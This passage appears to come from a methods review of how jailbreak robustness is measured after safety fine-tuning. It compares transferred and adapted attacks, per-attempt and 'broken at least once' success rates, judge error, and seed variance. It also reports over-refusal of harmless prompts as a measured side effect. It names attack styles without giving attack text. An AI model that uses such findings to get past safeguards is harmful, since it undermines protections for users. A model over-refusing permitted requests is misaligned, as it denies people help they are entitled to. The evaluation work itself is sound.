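Kumar's judge, GPT-4o-mini, errs mostly by labelling harmful responses as safe. Kumar and colleagues report 23.5% harmful responses after standard DPO and 9.9% after their curriculum, and they argue that the judge's errors make this improvement conservative. The judge missed about 12% of harmful responses in the sample. If that share is the same after both methods, the true rates are about 26% and 10%, and the improvement is larger than reported.

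But the same errors also make up 13% of the responses the judge called safe. If that proportion held for every model, the true rates would be about 33% and 22%, and the improvement would be slightly smaller than reported. The first assumption seems more plausible, since a model that refuses firmly produces fewer harmful responses for a judge to miss. Separate human labels for each trained model would show which assumption is right.

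### Fixed, transferred and adapted attacks

A fixed attack template is the same for every model. It takes little effort to repeat and shows whether a model resists that particular text. Guan's team and the Barcelona team used only attacks of roughly this kind.

In a transferred attack, the attacker optimizes a prompt against one model and then uses it on another. Kumar and colleagues optimized suffixes against the original released models and then applied them to the tuned ones. In an adapted attack, the attacker works against the tuned model itself, using its responses or token probabilities to improve the prompt. Kumar and colleagues ran three adapted attacks, and the table gives the average ASR of those three alongside the ASR of the transferred suffixes.

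| Model and training | Transferred suffixes | Three adapted attacks, average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, standard DPO | 23.6% | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, curriculum | 10.4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard DPO | 31.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, curriculum | 13.4% | 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, standard DPO | 16.4% | 34% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, curriculum | 2.7% | 9% |

The adapted attacks succeeded more often than the transferred ones in all six rows, and the curriculum's relative advantage over standard DPO was smaller against them. On Qwen3-8B, the curriculum prevented more than half of the transferred attacks that had worked after standard DPO, but only about a fifth of the adapted ones. Some of this difference may come from the choice of attacks, since the adapted ones used different algorithms and only 40 harmful behaviours, compared with 398 for the transferred suffixes. Still, the transferred results alone would overstate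 how much the curriculum helps against a determined attacker.

Fu and colleagues found that adapted attacks can change which defence looks better. On five models, they compared their method with SFT on responses that those models had generated earlier. Their method did better against forced openings on all five, but worse on three against an attacker model that kept rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers. They describe this kind of search as a remaining limitation.

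### A small chance, many times over

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, and an attacker tries it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The average attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how many requests an attacker could eventually break, because real attempts aren't independent. A model with a 1% average ASR might comply with the same one request in 100 on every attempt and refuse the rest, so 100 attempts per request would still break only 1% of requests. Or each of 100 templates might work on a different 1% of requests, so an attacker who tried them all would break every request.

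Fu and colleagues therefore reported two numbers for 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. One is the average ASR over all attempts, and the other is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Attack | SFT, average | SFT, broken at least once | Self-distillation, average | Self-distillation, broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 1.4% | 90.6% | 0.7% | 61.6% |
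| Forced openings | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Persuasion | 1.5% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Adapted rewriting | 8.6% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

Human-written templates have an average ASR of only 0.7%, but an attacker who tried the whole collection would get harmful help with most of the behaviours. Every broken behaviour needs at least one success, so those two figures imply at least 80 or so attempts per behaviour. The number of attempts is fixed for each attack but differs between attacks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Adapted rewriting has the highest average in the last row, and its fairly low share of broken behaviours doesn't mean it is weaker than the templates.

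Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a safe response by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of safe responses, then over 100 independent attempts it would record at least one success for 90% of requests, even if the model never gave harmful help. The judge in Fu's template test must have had a lower false-positive rate, because it flagged only 0.7% of all attempts. But even a rate of 0.5% could account for a large part of the 61.6%. For a measure like this, it would be worth having a person check one apparent success for each behaviour.

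### Over-refusal depends on the test too

In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B refused 2.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts after self-distillation but 20.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are phrased like jailbreaks. A model can learn to answer harmless prompts that contain alarming words and still refuse harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks. A paper that used only XSTest would therefore report almost no over-refusal for this model.

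The way a study detects refusals also matters. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used keywords, as did Lu and colleagues, who looked for any of ten phrases in the first 300 characters. This method can miss a refusal in unusual words and can count an apology followed by full help as a refusal. It worked well enough for Lu and colleagues' comparison of two models, where the model trained on safety text had an advantage of 9.3 points by keyword and 8.2 points when a classifier judged the same responses.

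Guan and colleagues measured over-refusal with a language model that read up to 1,000 characters of each response and decided whether the response refused or significantly avoided helping. They describe a human check of their harm judge but not of their over-refusal judge.

### Chance differences between prompts and between runs

If a model gives harmful help on 10 of 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true attack success rate could plausibly be between 4% and 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. At the same 10% rate, the margin is about 9 points with the 40 behaviours in Kumar's adapted attacks and about 3 points with Guan's 313 prompts.

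A result of zero also has a margin of error. No attacks succeeded against Guan's Llama-3.1-8B after training on the filtered pairs, but with about 313 prompts, the true attack success rate on the tested template could still be as high as about 1%.

These margins assume that the prompts are independent, and jailbreak prompts often aren't. Egida, for example, repeats each request in many templates. A model that refuses a request in one template will probably refuse it in several others, so the true margin is wider than one calculated from the number of prompts. But when two models answer the same prompts, comparing their answers prompt by prompt can detect smaller differences than comparing their separate margins.

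Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with standard DPO three times, changing only the random seed, and the harmful response rate on AdvBench averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. A single run could easily have been 10 points above or below that average. In Guan's experiments with 787 to 1,500 preference pairs, the standard deviation of the attack success rate after DPO averaged only 1.8 points. It was even smaller with 100 and 200 pairs, but those runs had barely changed the model, so they had little room to differ.

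Differences in setup can substantially change the measured attack success rate (ASR). The untuned 1.5B model had an ASR of 60.6% in one of Guan's sensitivity checks and about 49% in another. The paper describes the same design for both, with 500 harmful prompts under three jailbreak conditions, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### A fairer test of data budgets

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) has the most careful plan for this kind of measurement. It proposes fixing a safety target and then measuring how the effort needed to reach it changes as models grow. For safety data, that means training on a series of dataset sizes and finding the smallest one that brings the attack success rate below a limit without causing too much over-refusal or loss of ability. A model that never reaches the target stays in the analysis, with its required dataset size recorded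 as "more than the largest size tested".

Canale has so far run only two reduced versions of the plan, which he preregistered. In the first, which used public data on small text classifiers, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The second studied chat-model problems such as sycophancy, but not jailbreaks.

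Setting limits in advance can change which dataset is the better choice. Suppose the target for Guan's 1.5B model is an ASR of at most 10%, with over-refusal no higher than the untuned model's 47.6%. Tuning on the 5,406 filtered pairs easily meets the ASR limit but raises over-refusal to 69.2%. Tuning on the 63,094 original pairs meets both limits, with an ASR of 9.9% and over-refusal of 40.4%, though the ASR is so close to the limit that another set of prompts might put it over. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same rule would favour the filtered pairs.

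The following design is a synthesis of parts from several studies, plus a comparison at a fixed number of updates, which none of the data curves above includes:

- **Starting models.** Use both a released model and one without safety training, and report them separately. Kumar and colleagues ran their method on released and stripped models.
- **Nested subsets.** Put every pair from a smaller dataset into the next larger one, so that a larger set adds pairs without replacing any. Keep the mix of pairs constant, as Kumar's team did for easy and hard pairs when they cut their data to 50% and 75%.
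- **Pairs and updates.** Train each subset twice, once for a fixed number of passes and once for a fixed number of updates.
- **Seeds.** Use at least three at every size, and draw new subsets for each seed.
- **Attacks.** Keep some topics and attack styles out of training, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did. Add attacks adapted to each tuned model, with a fixed number of attempts, and report both of the numbers that Fu and colleagues used. Canale also recommends a second attacker that grows with the target, because a fixed one may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's failures.
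- **Judges.** Have people label responses from every tuned model without knowing which model wrote them, and report missed harm and false alarms separately. Kumar's team hid the model from the annotators, and Guan and colleagues reported both error rates.
- **Side effects.** Set limits for over-refusal and loss of ability before training, as in Canale's plan, and use more than one over-refusal test.
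- **Further training.** Fine-tune every model on the same harmless examples and repeat the attacks, as Guan's team did.

With batches of 32, the two training schedules could look like this:

| Pairs | Updates in four passes | Passes in 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 16 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 4 |
| 16,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

If the attack success rate (ASR) falls with more pairs under both schedules, the extra pairs help. If it falls only in the four-pass runs, where larger datasets also get more updates, the extra updates probably caused most of the drop. Training for 64 passes over 250 pairs might make the model memorize the responses, so a poor result there would need a check on held-out pairs before it could be attributed to the size of the dataset.

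The 4,000-pair run is the same in both schedules, so this takes seven runs per seed, or 21 for three seeds. Kumar's 45 main runs, including testing, took 450 to 600 hours on one type of workstation GPU, or 10 to 13 hours each. At that rate, 21 runs would take roughly 210 to 280 GPU-hours for one model and one dataset, which a university group could manage. Retesting the models after further training would add to this, as would running adapted attacks on several hundred behaviours instead of 40.
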